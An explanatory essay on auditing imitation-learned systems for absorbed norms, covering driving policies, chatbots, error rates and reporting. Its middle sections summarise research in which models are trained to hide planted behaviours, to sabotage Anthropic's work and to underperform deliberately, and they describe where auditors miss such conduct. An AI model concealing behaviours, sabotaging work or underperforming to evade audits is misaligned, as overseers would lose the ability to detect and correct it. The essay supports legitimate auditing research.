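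A learner could reproduce the mixture of norms among its demonstrators. No group's norm would disappear, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot with two ways of doing a task can still succeed when something blocks one of them. This suits harmless variety, such as different ways of greeting a user, but it is dangerous for conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. If 60 percent of cars kept left and 40 percent kept right at random, two oncoming cars would choose conflicting sides in 48 percent of meetings (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Even if each car kept to one side for its whole journey, it would still meet cars using the other.

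Of these options, only asking people produces new evidence. Engineers can focus their questions on the situations where the groups' policies differ most, much as de Haan and colleagues did when they used a demonstrator's answers to identify the true causes of an action. But a car can't stop to ask at a junction, so engineers would have to ask in advance. The answers would depend on whether people were asked about facts or violations, and people might exaggerate if they expected their answers to influence the policy.

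Engineers can also avoid whatever some group would find very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this by using the low end of each chatbot response's range of scores. With one of their models, this cut the share of test prompts for which the harmful response scored higher than the safe one from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. However, this gives every group something close to a veto, so the chatbot may refuse too much.

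Koev proposes that the designer choose the balance between a car's own progress and its effect on other road users. The method learns to drive from everyone's recordings, but adds a term to the reward that steers the policy towards the chosen balance. Regulators could then inspect that setting instead of inferring it from the car's behaviour. Koev tested the method only in simulation, with artificial demonstrators, and also asks who should be entitled to choose the setting. Engineers who train on pooled recordings with squared error have already made such a choice, probably without noticing, and theirs is the only option described here that can make every car cross the line at 3.2 km/h.

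## Measuring how reliable an audit is and reporting its findings

Suppose an auditor tests the cloned driving policy for a suspected norm and finds no sign of it. The policy may lack the norm, or the test may have missed it. How much the auditor can conclude depends on the test's catch rate (how often it flags a norm that the learner has) and its false-alarm rate (how often it flags one that the learner lacks). With a catch rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a flag multiplies the odds that the policy has the norm by 0.60/0.05 = 12. A clean result multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. If the catch rate were only 10 percent, a flag would double the odds, and a clean result would multiply them by about 0.95, leaving them almost unchanged.

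An auditor can't measure these rates on an ordinary learner, because nobody knows which norms it has absorbed. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour, called a planted behaviour, into a model and give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, for example, reports that Anthropic's investigator agent found a model's planted goal in 42 percent of attempts.

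### AuditBench

*AuditBench* is a set of 56 language models with planted behaviours, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. There are 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. One model becomes steadily peppier as a conversation goes on, another defends the dignity of inanimate objects, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from demonstrations. For each behaviour, the researchers instructed another model to show it and recorded 6,000 conversations, half of them on ordinary subjects. The other half of the models learned from 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. The milder method used conversations from which a filter had removed any confession, and the stricter one also presented confessions as examples to avoid. Before this training, the models trained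 on demonstrations confessed on about 9 percent of test prompts, and those trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent. The stricter method reduced these rates to about 1 percent and 2 percent, respectively.

An investigator agent then questioned each model and made up to ten final guesses about its behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each set of tools and counted a run as successful if any guess matched.

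| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts; the model continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts; the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts; the tool writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

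In the three most successful tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 prompts at a time. Having the audited model write the user's message works well when the behaviour depends on who the user is. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When asked to play the user, models with this behaviour wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated such people. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely succeeded with chat alone. An auditor who can't see a chatbot's demonstrations could use the same technique to learn what kinds of people and requests they contained.

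Most tools that examine a model's internals helped less. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on the equivalent models trained on demonstrations. Under the stricter concealment, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

The training method mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents with mild concealment, but in 22.2 percent on models trained on demonstrations with strict concealment. On the second group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An imitation learner also learns from demonstrations, so an auditor should not expect the higher figures to apply to it.

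Allowing ten guesses makes the scores look better than they would in practice. If the agent makes ten guesses in every run and one of them is right in 58 percent of runs, only about one guess in 17 is correct. Someone auditing an unknown model would have to investigate all ten. Some of the other guesses may describe real habits that Llama already had, which the scoring ignores. Since every model in the set has a planted behaviour, the success rate also doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

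Different versions of the results give slightly different figures. The March 2026 announcement put the success rate with chat alone at about 37 percent, and the later paper gave 35.5 percent. Shenoy and colleagues compared their introspection adapter with existing tools and quoted 53 percent for the best of those tools, but the later paper gives 58.0 percent. A correction may explain some of the difference. The researchers found that an average of 11.2 percent of the examples in the data for the stricter concealment training ended with a message from the user instead of the model. Models trained on these examples learned to finish an answer and then invent the user's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

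The models had absorbed that habit from their examples without anyone planting it. The researchers found it by scanning 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for any behaviour other than the planted one, and it appeared in about a fifth of them.

### From evidence to a finding

The researchers also tested the tools without the agent. A judge that knew the planted behaviour looked for evidence of it in each tool's output. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent.

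Agents left good tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where agents could have a model continue plain text but had to write the prompts themselves, they never tried it. Other tools distracted them. When agents read summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditing tool, they questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs they used their questions to check ideas from the summaries. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have. Even good evidence did not always lead agents to the right conclusion. Petri's summaries directly described the peppy model's rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery.

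Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found a similar gap in Anthropic's auditing procedure. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and added two harmless versions as controls. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97 percent to each saboteur and below 50 percent to each control.

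The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence disappeared when the auditor summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A norm that applies only to unusual requests could disappear from an average in the same way.

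A trial on planted behaviours should therefore cover the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the output. It should also cover the instructions and material that an automated auditor receives, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that results can be sensitive to them. In one of its comparisons, giving the auditor a real codebase did not make its scenarios more realistic.

### How far the results carry over

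*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help find naturally occurring ones. One reason for doubt is that the way a behaviour gets into a model affects how easily a tool can find it.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small language models using seven training methods. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. They tried to find the quirks with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How well each tool worked still varied widely with the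 training method, and the methods that made one quirk easy to find did not reliably make another easy to find.

Activation oracles identified a quirk 16.3 percent of the time in models that learned it by imitating the answers of a model that already had it, compared with 41.1 percent in models trained on it directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the usual training data leaves traces that make a quirk easier to find, while an imitator's training data contains the quirk only within otherwise ordinary answers. Human demonstrators' norms also appear within ordinary behaviour, so such tools may do worse on a real imitation learner than on most models with planted quirks. However, the models tested had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones might give different results.

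Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, had earlier found that even a little ordinary text weakened the traces of fine-tuning.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule. The models scored only 85.7 percent as high as the original model on general conversation, and a judge could often tell their reasoning from the original's. Retraining by another method repaired much of the damage, and one tool for reading activations then tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Testing a tool on damaged models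 may therefore make it look worse than it is, while artificial training data may make it look better.

Absorbed norms differ from planted behaviours in other ways that make an audit easier. Engineers seldom train a learner to conceal its conventions, although asking about them would still miss most, since models trained on demonstrations confessed 9 percent of the time. A norm that affects nearly every response is easy to notice, and the agent in *AuditBench* usually detected flattery and self-promotion through ordinary conversation. The auditor may also have the demonstrations and the starting model, both of which that agent lacked. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing a model with a reference model.

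A real audit is harder mainly because the norms are many and unknown. In *AuditBench*, one correct guess completes the task, but a chatbot may have absorbed dozens of conventions, and finding five does not show whether there are five more or fifty. Absorbed norms also tend to look ordinary, so an auditor who would notice a model defending the dignity of a toaster might miss one that softens every criticism of a manager.

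Two separate audits can give a rough estimate of how many norms remain undiscovered. If one auditor confirms 12 norms, another confirms 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the second auditor found half of the first one's norms. If the second auditor also found half of all the norms, there are 12 × 10/6 = 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different norms, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both auditors will tend to find the most obvious norms. The estimate also fails if they share blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a second AI agent to check the first, and rates this no better than letting the first agent review itself, because both use the same model family and the same data connections.

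The most relevant trial would use copies of the learner under audit. Engineers could add 20 new conventions to a chatbot's demonstrations, such as ending every answer about travel with a question, and make some common and others rare. They would train one copy on the edited demonstrations and one on the originals, then give both to an auditor who doesn't know which is which. If the auditor found 12 of the 20 conventions, the catch rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 39 to 78 percent. The auditor should report the rate for rare conventions separately, because it will probably be much lower.

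### False alarms

Even a fairly good test can produce a list of findings that are mostly wrong. Suppose an auditor tests 200 candidate rules, of which the learner has really absorbed 10. The test catches 60 percent of the real rules and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

real rules flagged: 10 × 0.60 = 6

false alarms: 190 × 0.05 = 9.5

Only about 6 of the 15.5 flagged rules, or 39 percent, are real. This share depends heavily on how plausible the candidates were before testing. If 50 of the 200 candidates were real, the same test would flag 30 real rules and 7.5 false ones, so 80 percent of the flagged rules would be real.

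The auditor can improve the list by retesting the flagged rules in new situations. This removes most false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a flaw in the test. For example, if adding a pedestrian to the simulator always hides part of the stop sign, the policy will seem to react to pedestrians in every new scene too. To detect such flaws, the auditor can run the same tests on a similar control model that has not learned from these demonstrators.

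Suppose 4 of the 9.5 false alarms come from flaws that also affect the control, and the other 5.5 come from chance. The second round is larger, so it catches 90 percent of the real rules that reach it and repeats only 5 percent of the chance results.

| Stage | Real rules | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 6 | 9.5 | 39% |
| After fresh situations | 5.4 | 4.3 | 56% |
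| After fresh situations and a control model | 5.4 | 0.3 | 95% |

These steps do not find the four real rules that the first test missed. An auditor who plans to test again can set a more lenient threshold in the first round, which would catch more real rules.

An audit's result can depend on which control is used. In Treutlein and colleagues' trial, even the two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released version of Claude. An auditor who compared all five models with the released version would have spotted the sabotaging ones easily, but might have wrongly flagged the harmless ones too. A control should therefore have gone through the same kind of training as the learner, apart from the demonstrations in question. Audits need a control because their methods can produce false positives. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33 percent of answers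 from two models trained to underperform, but also in 15.8 percent of answers from comparable models with other planted behaviours.

If the control is the learner's own starting model, it may already follow a rule that the learner follows. Such a rule is not a false alarm, though the learner probably did not get it from these demonstrators. The auditor should keep it on the list and note that it predates the imitation training.

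### What to report

An audit report should first state which version of the learner the auditor tested, with which tools and instructions, how many candidate rules there were, and which situations the tests left out. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* also calls for the measured error rates of any AI agent that acts as auditor. A trial on planted behaviours and controls can supply these rates.

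For each rule, the report should give its exact wording and scope, how often the learner follows it (with an interval), and which rival explanations the tests excluded. It should also give the share of demonstrators who follow the rule and the share who endorse it when asked. The share of demonstrators who follow a rule can differ greatly from the share of recordings in which it is followed, as it did when ten delivery drivers supplied most of the stop-sign approaches.

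Part of the report on the cloned driving policy might look like this. It covers only all-way stop signs in dry weather, and the figures are invented.

| Rule | Learner follows it (95% interval) | Drivers who follow it | Drivers who endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay off the petrol station forecourt | 100% (above 99%) | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Stop fully if the view is blocked, even if nobody is near | 82% (76–87%) | 5 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
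| Roll past a waiting pedestrian if the view is clear | 83% (77–88%) | 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Roll through if nobody is near and the view is clear | 91% (86–94%) | 45 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

For the rule about blocked views, the report would add that no other road users were nearby in these tests, so the policy could not have been reacting to them. If a parked van blocked the view every time, the policy might have been reacting to vans, and the report should say that the tests did not rule this out.

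The interviewer should read the rule aloud as worded and ask separately whether the driver follows it and whether a car should follow it. The answers can differ, as most of these drivers say a car should stop fully when the view is blocked, but few do so themselves.

### Keeping, writing down or training out a rule

The drivers' answers to the second question help the engineers decide what to do. Nearly all the drivers follow and endorse the forecourt rule, so the engineers can keep it as it is. Most drivers want the rule about blocked views, but few follow it, so the next policy trained on similar recordings could easily lose it. The engineers should write this rule down so they can choose demonstrations that teach it and test every new version for it.

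The engineers should train the policy not to roll past a waiting pedestrian. Hardly any driver does this or wants a car to do it, and the policy seems to have learned it only because the recordings contained so few pedestrians at junctions with a clear view. The engineers can fix this by recording more such encounters. Before removing a rule that demonstrators follow but can't justify, they should check whether it serves some purpose. Cooks who add ash to maize, for example, may not know that it protects people from pellagra.

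The drivers are divided about rolling through empty junctions, and an auditor has no authority to decide for them. Their views may not be decisive anyway, since pedestrians bear much of the risk and the law may forbid what drivers prefer. Tesla trained its system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. The engineers should record whatever they decide, because a later auditor could otherwise mistake a deliberate choice for an accident.

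Training a rule out of a learner produces a different learner, which the old audit does not cover. Retraining can change which of two behaviours a policy prefers even when the demonstrations stay the same. Removing one fault can expose another. After Anthropic left out training that it had linked to dishonesty, the resulting Claude model was easier to scam.

The correction to *AuditBench* is a good example of how to check a changed model. The researchers took the model that had most often invented users' replies, retrained it on the corrected data and sampled 200 answers to each of 20 prompts. The share flagged for invented replies fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. In wider tests, three of the retrained models kept about 95 percent of the original model's ability to follow instructions, but sometimes made up facts or went off topic. The researchers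 regard these problems as normal side effects of this kind of fine-tuning.

For the driving policy, the engineers would check that the car now stops for pedestrians at junctions with a clear view. They would also retest the rules they meant to keep and search again for new ones. The new tests should use junctions that did not appear in the added recordings, since the policy may have learned to stop only at the junctions in those recordings.
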